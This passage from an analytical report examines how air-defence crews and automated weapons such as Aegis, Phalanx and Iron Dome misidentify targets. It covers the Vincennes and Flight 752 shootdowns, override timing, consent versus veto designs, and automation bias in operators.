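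One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. Operators aboard the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, also judged that the aircraft was civilian, and the frigate's captain saw no threat to his own ship. His task was easier than Rogers's because the airliner was not heading for his ship and his crew was not fighting gunboats.

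The pilot either did not hear the warnings or did not realise they were meant for him. Some on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", while those on the civil distress frequency addressed an unidentified aircraft. The pilot was talking to air traffic control and never answered. Crowe considered him negligent for not monitoring the distress frequency.

The airliner's position in its airway also misled the crew. It was well inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3 or 4 miles from the centre, but the ship's screen showed the airway as a single line, drawn slightly west of the true centre. Rogers knew from experience that airliners usually kept close to the centre and thought the offset was suspicious.

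#### A reported descent and a recorded climb

The tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship by 1,000 feet per mile. Between 16 and 12 miles, the ship's system recorded a climb of 285 feet per mile. At those rates, the reported and recorded altitudes would move apart by more than 5,000 feet over the four miles.

Several other members of the crew later remembered a low or falling altitude. Their testimony can be compared with the recordings:

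| Crew member | Moment | Remembered | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air controller | 15 miles away | 7,700 ft | 11,000 ft |
| Civil-frequency radio operator | Last warning | 7,800 ft, 450 knots | About 11,000 ft, 370 knots |
| Identification supervisor | During the engagement | 7,800 ft, 445 knots, descending | 12,000 ft, 380 knots, climbing |
| Tactical information coordinator | 15 miles away | 11,000 ft | About 11,000 ft |

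The coordinator therefore remembered the correct altitude from shortly before he reported the descent. The investigation's medical advisers thought that stress, fatigue and his certainty that he was watching an F-14 might have led him to misread or reject data that did not fit. They called this "scenario fulfilment". Crowe doubted that the three other people who supported the coordinator had reached their view independently.

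Another possible explanation is that the crew called up an outdated track number. When the computers recognised that the Vincennes and the Sides were tracking the same aircraft, they dropped the Vincennes's number, 4474, and kept the one from the Sides, 4131. Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. An operator aboard the Vincennes who called up the old number for five seconds would have seen that aircraft's speed, 448 knots. Two of his colleagues remembered very similar speeds, 445 and 450 knots, though this may be a coincidence. The tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his air-defence adviser called up on their displays, so the investigators could not tell whether either man saw the wrong aircraft's data.

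The displays made it hard to notice that an aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to read it as a number on a small display and compare it with an earlier reading. Crist pointed out that the air-defence adviser had such a display in front of him but did not use it to check the shouted reports. The adviser later testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Crowe recommended that engineers look at adding the words "ascending" and "descending" to the large screens.

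#### Whether the errors changed the decision

Crowe argued that the mistakes were not decisive, because without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" flying towards a ship already in combat, and Rogers would have had the same few minutes. He also argued that an attacker could have struck from the airliner's true altitude. But Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

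Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from a fighter, so he was still willing to let evidence change his mind. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing at a steady speed and sending only a civil code might have persuaded him to wait again, though little distance remained.

The captain of the USS Vincennes decided to fire, and his crew's errors supported that decision. The recorded altitude, speed and IFF code were more accurate than the crew's account. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times article, similarly reported that the crew had misinterpreted data from the Aegis system.

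Even with accurate data, the crew would still have had to judge what the aircraft was. Crowe emphasised that Aegis was not designed to recognise aircraft types. An automatic system using the same data might have avoided the false report that the aircraft was descending, but it could still have fired if its rules treated every unidentified aircraft from Iran as an enemy.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

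On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had left its airspace open to civil flights.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board reported in its final report of March 2021 that the crew of a mobile short-range missile launcher had moved it and failed to realign it with north. Every bearing on its display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees. An error of this size makes an aircraft 10 km from the launcher appear 16 km from its real position. The airliner was southeast of the launcher and flying northwest, but to the operator it appeared to be approaching from the west-southwest and flying northeast.

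The operator tried to report the object to his command centre, but his message did not get through. Procedures required him to obtain approval before firing, but he launched the first missile without it, roughly 45 seconds after noticing the object and 20 seconds after trying to report it. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

As with Flight 655, the radar had detected a real aircraft and someone misinterpreted the data. The misalignment made it harder to match the track with an airliner leaving the airport, but it would not have changed the aircraft's measured speed, altitude or rate of climb, which could have helped to distinguish it from a cruise missile. The lack of a military IFF reply did not help to identify the aircraft, since an airliner could not have given one.

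In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner. The team placed much of the responsibility on senior officials who had failed to manage known risks, and criticised Iran for not supporting its explanation with enough evidence. The claim of misalignment, in particular, rests on Iran's own account. Both reports agree that the operator decided to fire without authorisation from his superiors.

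### Three American fighters over Kuwait

Three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. U.S. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members ejected and survived.

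Later press reports pointed to another aircraft rather than the ground battery that "air defences" had suggested. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. The Wall Street Journal attributed the account to people familiar with the preliminary findings. Reuters could not confirm it independently, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

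Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, citing the Journal, reports that Kuwaiti forces were on their highest alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If this is correct, the pilot may have received the wrong identification along with his targets, much as Rogers received the label "F-14". But the public accounts do not establish who or what labeled the F-15Es hostile, or whether the aircraft responded to an IFF interrogation.

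The defenders had also recently failed to detect a real threat. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Such a loss would give any crew a reason to fire sooner, but no published evidence connects it to the decision to shoot at the F-15Es.

Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the U.S. Congressional Research Service counted all three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, but that, as of September, public information had not fully explained the misidentification. On the available evidence, a pilot fired the missiles, but it is not known whether a computer contributed to his mistake.

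### Lasers on the Texas border

Small drones have also been misidentified outside war zones. In February 2026, the U.S. military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The drone belonged to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, according to members of Congress quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026).

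In a joint statement, the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the border agency confirmed the engagement, describing a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, but did not acknowledge the mistake. Slayton (2026), in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*, pointed out that the statement did not mention who owned the drone or which weapon had hit it.

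The border agency had not told the military that its drone would be in the area, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The crew correctly classified the object as a drone but misidentified whose it was. If the report is right, better sensors might have made it clearer that the object was a drone without showing who owned it. A shared flight plan could have prevented the error with little effort.

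About two weeks earlier, the border agency had used a military laser near El Paso. CBS News reported that the target was a party balloon mistaken for a cartel's drone, which would be a classification error. The Los Angeles Times reported that the laser hit nothing. Its use still disrupted civil aviation because the agencies had not finished assessing the risks to aircraft. The FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso up to 18,000 feet but lifted it after about eight hours, according to Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026), in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*.

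The reports attribute both firings to government agencies, which suggests that people ordered them. They do not explain how the operators selected their targets or how much a computer helped identify them.

The military has continued to use lasers at the border. Officials credited one system with bringing down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. That count alone is not enough to judge how reliably crews identify what they shoot at, which also depends on how many shots were mistaken and how many harmless objects crews correctly left alone.

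## Operating modes and the conditions for automatic fire

A weapon in service usually has several conditions that must all hold before it may fire on its own, rather than the single score threshold in the signal-detection example. The crew also choose a mode, which determines whether the weapon fires at a track that meets the conditions or only recommends firing. A separate hold-fire control blocks every shot in all modes.

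A made-up rule for a ship might have these five conditions:

| Condition | Harmless object that could meet it |
| --- | --- |
| Within a set distance of the ship | An airliner in an airway overhead |
| Faster than a set speed | A friendly fighter |
| Heading for the ship | A helicopter about to land on it |
| No valid IFF reply | An aircraft with a broken transponder |
| Ship at its highest alert | Anything in the area at the time |

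The last condition, the alert level, depends on whether commanders expect an attack rather than on the track, so it serves as a proxy for the base rate of attacks.

Limiting the area in which a weapon operates can sometimes substitute for IFF. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that released a torpedo when its sonar detected an enemy submarine. The mine ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were and could avoid them. Area was also a concern with LOCAAS, an American weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong object was too high, especially over larger areas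 and longer missions.

### Phalanx

The Phalanx gun carries out a whole engagement from a single mount, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns. Its search radar finds an object and its computer evaluates the threat. The mount then turns towards the target, a second radar tracks it, and the gun fires until the computer classifies the target as destroyed. Naval Gazing, a hobby site, puts the reaction time to a new target at about three seconds.

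In automatic mode, the computer carries out the whole sequence without an order. In manual mode, it identifies a threat and recommends fire, and an operator then fires the gun from a control panel.

Published distances for automatic fire differ. NavWeaps reports that the version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 m and engages at about 3,600 m, while Naval Gazing reports that the gun opens fire at 2,000 yards (1,800 m). The two sites may be describing different versions of the gun. A missile flying at 300 m/s would cover the gap between the two firing distances in six seconds.

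The early versions had no link to a ship's wider self-defence system. An officer in the combat information centre might know that a low-flying aircraft was friendly, but this information presumably did not reach the gun's computer. The crew could act on it only by taking the gun out of automatic mode, which makes it easier to understand why the Stark's captain was wary of that mode.

### Aegis

Aegis crews can set many of the conditions themselves. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who managed the system's missile defence programme, explained how in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a public interview at a Washington think tank. Crews write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, and the system then acts on the parameters they have set. The rules work with four levels of automation:

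| Aegis setting | What the system does | Who launches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Leaves the work to the operators | An operator |
| Semi-auto | Suggests an action | An operator |
| Auto | Prepares the engagement up to the launch | An operator or the system, as the crew have chosen |
| Auto special | Carries out the whole engagement | The system |

The first two settings are both manual engagement in the sense used here. "Auto" may be either manual or automatic, so one cannot tell from the name alone whether a person must consent to the shot. Druggan said that crews use auto special only in certain situations.

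A crew could, for example, write one statement that allows automatic fire at very fast, low tracks coming from the open sea and another that requires consent for anything in a civil airway. A missile flying along the airway would meet both, so the crew also need to know which statement prevails. The ship reacts more slowly to missiles in the airway if consent always prevails, but if automatic fire prevails, an error in the measured speed or height could cause the system to engage an airliner.

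No missile can launch while the fire integrity switch is set to non-firing, whatever the statements allow. The sailors on duty at the consoles, called watch standers, control this switch. Druggan stressed that the captain remains accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship, and that no one in the Navy can blame an algorithm for a mishap.

Crews also write doctrine statements for identification, so a label assigned by one rule can become a condition in another. Aboard the Vincennes, standing guidance labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". If an automatic rule had required a track to come from Iran and to carry that label, the second condition would have excluded no track that met the first.

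*Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a thesis from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, goes further and proposes that the computer check and enforce all the rules of engagement, leaving people only the power to override. This is easier to justify for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, because a ballistic missile heading for a defended place is clearly an attack. The rules for aircraft often depend on the pilot's intention, which the Stark's crew misjudged even though they had correctly identified the aircraft. A doctrine statement can use speed and course in place of intention, but an airliner can match an attacker in both.

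Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin told The War Zone that Aegis can now display the probabilities or the reasons behind its choices. Operators can use these to judge its advice, but only if they have time to read them.

### Iron Dome

Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts short-range rockets, engages a rocket only if it threatens a protected place. Its radar measures the first part of the rocket's flight, and a computer extrapolates the path to the ground. The battery can intercept a rocket predicted to land in a town or another protected place, but it does not fire at one predicted to land in open ground.

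Identity matters much less here than it does aboard a ship. No friendly aircraft flies like an unpowered rocket, and friendly artillery shells travel the other way. The probability of a threat is therefore close to 100%, and the main uncertainty is where the rocket will land. Let *q* be the probability that it lands in a protected place, *M* the harm it would do there, *K* the reduction in its chance of getting through, and *C* the value of the interceptor. Firing is worthwhile when:

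*q* > *C* / (*K* × *M*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rocket causes $1 million of harm if it hits a town, that *K* is 0.9 and that an interceptor is worth $50,000. The threshold for *q* is then 5.6%. If the predicted impact point has a standard deviation of 300 m in the direction of the town, the battery should intercept rockets expected to land up to about 480 m outside the town's edge. When stocks run low, each remaining interceptor is worth more. If an interceptor is worth $200,000, the threshold rises to 22% and the margin shrinks to about 230 m.

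This rule fails if the map shows a camp or a new settlement as open ground, because the people there get no protection, however accurate the radar is. It also depends on a predictable path. A drone or cruise missile can turn, so the computer cannot extrapolate its impact point in the same way, and the crew again have to work out whose it is. The rule does not settle who orders the shot, because the same calculation can lead to an automatic launch or to a recommendation.

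### Five conditions at once

Each added condition prevents some false engagements but also blocks automatic fire at some real threats. If a real threat meets each of five conditions 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all five 90.4% of the time (0.98⁵). About one threat in ten gets no automatic response. The loss can't exceed 10%, the sum of the five failure rates. It can be smaller if the failures tend to occur together, for example because a poor track spoils the estimates of both speed and course.

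Failures that occur together have the opposite effect on false engagements. Suppose that 10% of harmless aircraft meet each condition. If the conditions are independent, only one harmless aircraft in 100,000 meets all five. But if the same 10% meet every condition, one in 10 meets all five, and the last four conditions rule out no additional aircraft.

An intermediate case is more realistic. A damaged friendly fighter may fly home fast, towards the ship, with a broken transponder, during an attack. It would meet all five conditions in the made-up rule above. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is in this situation, and the conditions are independent for the rest.

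| Number of conditions | Threats that meet all | Harmless aircraft that meet all, if independent | Harmless aircraft that meet all, if one in 1,000 always does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 81.7% | Almost none | 0.10% |

Over the 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq war, five independent conditions would have allowed automatic fire on 0.4 coalition aircraft, or 41 once damaged fighters are included. Adding five more conditions of the same sort would save none of those 41, and the system would fail to engage another 9% of threats. A condition that a damaged friendly fighter fails could save them, such as a requirement that no flight plan or position report matches the track.

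Designers could also let the system fire when any four of the five conditions hold, and it would then engage 99.6% of threats. If the conditions were independent, the number of aircraft wrongly cleared for fire in 2003 would rise from 0.4 to 19, but with the damaged fighters included it would rise only from 41 to 60. Whether the change looks reckless or fairly acceptable therefore depends on how often the conditions fail together, which designers need to measure as well as how often each one fails. Some conditions should be excluded from the count. For example, a valid encrypted IFF reply should block automatic fire on its own.

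### Chaff, a battleship and a tow aircraft

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles. The Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. The battleship's former executive officer put the number at about four. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*.

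The accounts differ on when and why this happened. The Department of Defense places it during a real attack, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later the same day, after the Gloucester had left. In that version, another British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile and sent out a warning. The Missouri released chaff in response, and the chaff set off the Jarrett's gun.

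The Department of Defense also calls the burst a malfunction, without identifying a fault. If the chaff met the gun's conditions, the equipment may have worked as its designers intended and the conditions were inadequate. A drifting cloud should fail a speed test, and neither account explains why this one did not. Clearly, though, no condition protected a friendly ship behind the target. A rule that blocked fire in the Missouri's direction would have prevented the damage but left a gap in the Jarrett's defences on that side.

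The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, during a peacetime exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target so that the crew of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri could practise firing their Phalanx gun. The gun hit the aircraft instead, as The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts. Both crew members ejected and survived. Officials first suspected a mechanical failure, but the eventual explanation was human error.

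The aircraft and its target had the same speed and course and nearly the same height, so conditions based on those measurements could not distinguish them. They differed only in position, and published accounts disagree about the distance between them. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said that the cable was only 100 m long. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have followed about 23 seconds behind in the first case and just over half a second behind in the second. A crew could reasonably be expected to wait 23 seconds for the target to appear, but if the gap was only half a second, the exercise itself was unsafe.

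The published account does not specify the gun's mode. An operator in manual mode could have made this mistake by accepting a recommendation to fire at the wrong object, so the accident is not clear evidence against automatic fire. The Navy has since added cameras to Phalanx, which let operators see what the gun is pointing at.

### The last layer aboard USS Gravely

The case for keeping the gun's firing conditions simple rests on a missile that the ship's other weapons failed to stop. CENTCOM (2024), the U.S. military command for the Middle East, stated that the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile from Yemen on 30 January 2024 and that the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injury or damage. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reported that the missile came within a mile and that Phalanx shot it down. American destroyers had intercepted earlier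 missiles at eight miles or more.

Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of one type of Houthi cruise missile at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile would hit the ship in about five seconds from one mile away and in 42 seconds from eight miles away.

A defence official declined to explain why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that the missile may have flown so low that the ship detected it late. Another possibility is that the crew fired other weapons and missed. The gun fired at about its maximum effective range, which NavWeaps gives as 1,490 m, a little under a mile.

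Like the Yugiri account, the reports on the Gravely do not give the gun's mode, so they cannot prove that automatic fire saved the ship. They do show how little room there is for extra conditions at this stage. If a failed condition holds back a longer-range missile, the crew still have other weapons, but if it holds back the gun, they have only decoys. The rule from the cost calculation also supports having few conditions, because firing in the last seconds greatly reduces a real missile's chance of getting through. The innermost weapon should therefore have the fewest conditions, and its designers should look for other ways to make a false engagement less harmful.

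The land version of Phalanx, which the U.S. Army sent to Iraq in 2005 to shoot at mortar rounds and rockets, fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves, while the naval gun fires solid metal ones. According to NavWeaps, the change was meant to reduce the risk of civilian and friendly casualties. Self-destructing rounds would not have stopped the Jarrett's gun from firing at chaff, but they might have kept the burst from reaching the Missouri.

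### Consent in newer systems

Vehicle protection systems leave the least time for human approval. Trophy, an Israeli system that several armies fit to tanks, detects an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit the vehicle and fires only if it will, which is Iron Dome's rule on a much smaller scale. A rocket fired from 200 m away at 250 m/s arrives in 0.8 seconds, so the crew cannot approve each shot. They consent by switching the system on, and before doing so they have to consider the risk to soldiers walking beside the tank.

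Some counter-drone weapons require a person's consent for each shot. SMASH, an Israeli rifle sight that the U.S. and British armies have bought, tracks a small drone that the soldier has chosen. It releases the shot when a hit is likely, but only while the soldier holds the trigger.

Some newer conditions may also be harder for a crew to understand than a doctrine statement. Druggan told CSIS that engineers already use artificial intelligence on archived test data to improve the algorithms Aegis uses to distinguish a ballistic missile's warhead from the objects around it. A specification that a computer has derived from terabytes of data may need testing as a whole, whereas a captain can check a rule about speed and distance line by line.

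Two publications differ on where people should exercise control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so the military should certify the design before awarding a contract. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, argues that policy should focus less on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and should define the human judgment required throughout the engagement.

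The first argument fits the early Phalanx better than Aegis. The Jarrett's crew could change their gun's mode but apparently had no way to make it distinguish chaff from a missile. An Aegis crew can rewrite their doctrine statements at sea, so certification before purchase would cover only part of what determines when the system fires. Deveraux's approach would cover the rest, including the officer who writes a statement hours before any track appears. That approach would also make the officer's task harder, because a statement written for a heavy attack can still be in force when the attack is over and most aircraft in the sky are friendly.

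## What an operator can stop in the time left

If an outdated doctrine statement clears a system to fire at a friendly aircraft, the crew's last chance to prevent the shot is to complete an override within the override window. That window is very short for a gun like Phalanx, which reportedly reacts to a new target in about three seconds.

### The steps of an override

An operator has to notice that the system is about to act, understand what it is about to do, decide whether it is wrong, and press a control. The system then takes some time to respond. Researchers have often timed similar steps in drivers.

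Marc Green published a much-cited review of braking times in 2000. It identified expectation as the major influence on them, as Markkula et al. (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, note. Green, in *Driver Reaction Time*, a shorter account of the same subject, divides the times into parts:

| Situation | Perceive and decide | Move the foot | Brakes engage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
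| The driver expects to brake | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| A common signal, such as brake lights, comes unexpectedly | 1.05 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.55 s |
| A pedestrian or car appears from the side | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 1.8 s |

Nearly all the extra time in the lower rows is spent perceiving and deciding. Using a phone or an in-car display adds 0.3 seconds to a second or more. Green's estimates assume daylight and good visibility, and he now warns that no standard reaction time can exist.

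These drivers were already in control of the car, whereas an operator who supervises an automatic weapon is more like a driver whose car has been driving itself. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments in which drivers took back control after an alert or a hazard. The experiments had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average take-over times, one for each set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

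Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound or vibration instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. But if the figure for the type of alert holds at a weapons console, adding a sound to a visual warning would save nearly half of a three-second window. A crew would lose that time by switching the sound off, as the operator aboard the Stark did with his missile alarm.

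### Why a weapons crew may need longer

An average take-over time is a poor guide to how long the window should be. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer than the average and that collisions happen among these outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that take-over times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

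In the most urgent situations, the average response time was 2.25 seconds. Suppose individual times have this mean, a standard deviation of 1 second and a long tail of slow responses (a log-normal distribution). A 2.25-second window would then be too short for 42% of people, and a three-second window would be too short for 19%. To include 99% of people, the window would have to last 5.5 seconds.

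These times are probably lower bounds for a weapons crew, because take-over time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not that was the right response. A driver can usually see the obstacle, and braking is often sensible even before the driver fully understands the situation. An air-defence operator has to work out from a symbol and some numbers whether the computer has made a mistake. Aboard the Vincennes, just checking whether the airliner was climbing meant comparing two readings on a small display.

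A veto is also a more complex task than the simplest laboratory tests of reaction time, in which people respond to every signal. The operator has to respond to a wrong engagement and leave the correct ones alone. Green reports that people are always slower when they have to discriminate like this. When each signal requires a different response, reaction time follows the formula:

reaction time = *a* + *b* × log₂ *N*

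Each doubling of the number of alternatives adds the same amount of time, *b*, to an operator's response, where *b* is a constant for the task. Choosing among eight engagements therefore takes 2*b* longer than choosing between two. People are also slower to respond immediately after another response, so in a large attack, an operator who has just stopped one shot will be slower to stop the next.

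The operator may also have to consult others. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). Most did not consider identification a problem if crews followed the procedures, and some pointed out that no soldier has to identify a track alone. Consulting others protects against one person's mistake but takes time. The interviewees said that several tracks at once, a system fault or incoming orders can make operators indecisive and delay critical tasks.

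A trained operator may be faster than a driver. Green suggests about 0.3 seconds for a shooter who is already tracking a target, and an operator with a finger on the hold-fire control might do as well, but this figure leaves out most of the judgment. More importantly, the overall driver average of 2.72 seconds exaggerates what people need in an emergency, because drivers often take longer when they can, averaging 3.95 seconds in the least urgent situations. Even the urgent average would use up three quarters of a three-second window before the operator had checked whether the computer was right.

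### Consent and veto

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, described ten levels of automation. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies them to air defence. At level 5, which corresponds to manual engagement, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level 6, which corresponds to an automatic mode with an override window, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

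If the operator responds too late, a consent system does not fire, while a veto system does. The table below applies this rule to the 11 Patriot engagements that the Defense Science Board listed for 2003, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. It uses the distribution of response times above and assumes the operator always judges correctly.

| Length of window | Operators too late | Missiles missed under consent | Aircraft fired on under a veto |
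| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 s | 77% | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 s | 19% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 6 s | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A longer window reduces both errors, but their ratio stays at nine to two because the same late responses cause both. With these numbers, consent is the better design only if a false engagement does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a missed missile. The result depends on the base rate. In the earlier example of a classifier that raised 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones, consent is better unless a missed missile does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a false engagement.

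Experiments have not settled whether people perform better when a system needs their consent to act or when it acts unless they veto it. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* cites two earlier studies of people supervising simulated drones. In the first, people performed better with consent than with a veto or manual control. The second found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell then tested a veto against three designs with less automation. Twelve participants, three per design, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. In the veto design, the computer armed and fired the weapons, but up to 30 seconds beforehand it displayed a box that let the participant stop it. In the other designs, participants gave the arming and firing orders themselves, with varying amounts of help from the display. Chat messages sometimes cancelled a target,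 and the researchers counted how often the drones hit cancelled targets.

This happened once in the quieter sessions, which had 7 unexpected events, and seven times in the busier ones, which had 13. Participants with the veto scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, but they hit more cancelled targets than those with two of the other designs, which Cummings and Mitchell suspected was due to complacency.

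This is weak evidence against vetoes. The difference between the designs was not statistically significant, though the difference between quiet and busy sessions was. The participants with the least automation also made more errors, which complacency towards a computer cannot explain. Slow reactions are an unlikely cause, because thirty seconds is about eleven times the average take-over time in cars. The participants may instead have missed the message or failed to connect it with the shot. A longer window would not have helped then, but marking the cancellation on the target might have.

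### Accepting the computer's answer

An operator who has enough time may still approve a wrong shot because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested for this bias while designing controls for a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, the operator must choose which missile to send. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike, too many for one person to compare by hand.

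In the experiment, 64 engineering students trained for 90 minutes and passed a quiz. Each then solved two problems using a printed grid of missiles and targets. In one problem, icons on the grid ranked the computer's three best options. Half of the students had received a piece of intelligence that the computer could not take into account, which made its ranking wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the icons (*p* < 0.001) but were not significantly more accurate (*p* = 0.222). Those given a wrong recommendation made more errors than those given a correct one (*p* = 0.024) but took no longer to decide, so they apparently did not check more carefully when the icons conflicted with the intelligence.

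The experiment provides evidence of automation bias but does not prove it. Students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of information to consider, which may have made their problem harder with or without the icons. The statistical test was meant for paired answers, but each student apparently saw only one recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain write that the result does not establish cause and effect. As a precaution, they still designed their next prototype so that the computer found the missiles that could reach a target but did not rank them.

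They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice performed better than pilots without any, but pilots with wrong advice performed worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that an aid should display information without recommending an action unless it is perfectly reliable.

This seems to contradict Inagaki's finding that pilots needed direct advice, "Go" or "Abort", to keep authority throughout a take-off. But people dealing with ice or a new target can usefully check more than a pilot can during a take-off run, because they have more time and may have information the computer lacks. For a missile defence, this suggests giving the crew direct advice in the last seconds and showing them the evidence earlier, while they can still question it.

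Patriot crews do not consider automation bias a major problem. Drzymala and colleagues asked interviewees to rank eight difficulties by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Automation bias averaged 3.0, and an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Most soldiers said the Army's training had stressed the consequences of bias so heavily that they would not simply defer to the system.

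These rankings are opinions, and people may not notice their own bias. Warrant officers who specialise in the system ranked automation bias higher than other soldiers did, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The two difficulties are related, because an operator who does not know how a fault affects the display has little reason to doubt what it shows.

Telling operators how reliable a system is could help them decide when to doubt it. Hawley and colleagues cite Lee and See, two researchers on trust in automation, who argue that training should cover how reliable a system is expected to be, why it makes mistakes and which situations affect it. A single percentage would not be enough, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common real threats are. Operators who learned the figure for a heavy attack would trust the same classifier far too much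 in a war like the one in 2003.

### Long watches, false alarms and lost practice

Operators on long watches are less likely to notice a problem. Hawley and colleagues report from research on vigilance that even highly motivated people find it difficult to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Deployed Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to Drzymala and colleagues, though they presumably do not watch the screen throughout.

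Vigilance is hard to practise before a deployment because soldiers rarely monitor the system for long periods in training. Designers sometimes try to keep operators alert by having them fill in a log, but people can do this without thinking about what the entries mean. More experienced interviewees also thought that tired operators relied more on the system, which would make automation bias worse late in a shift.

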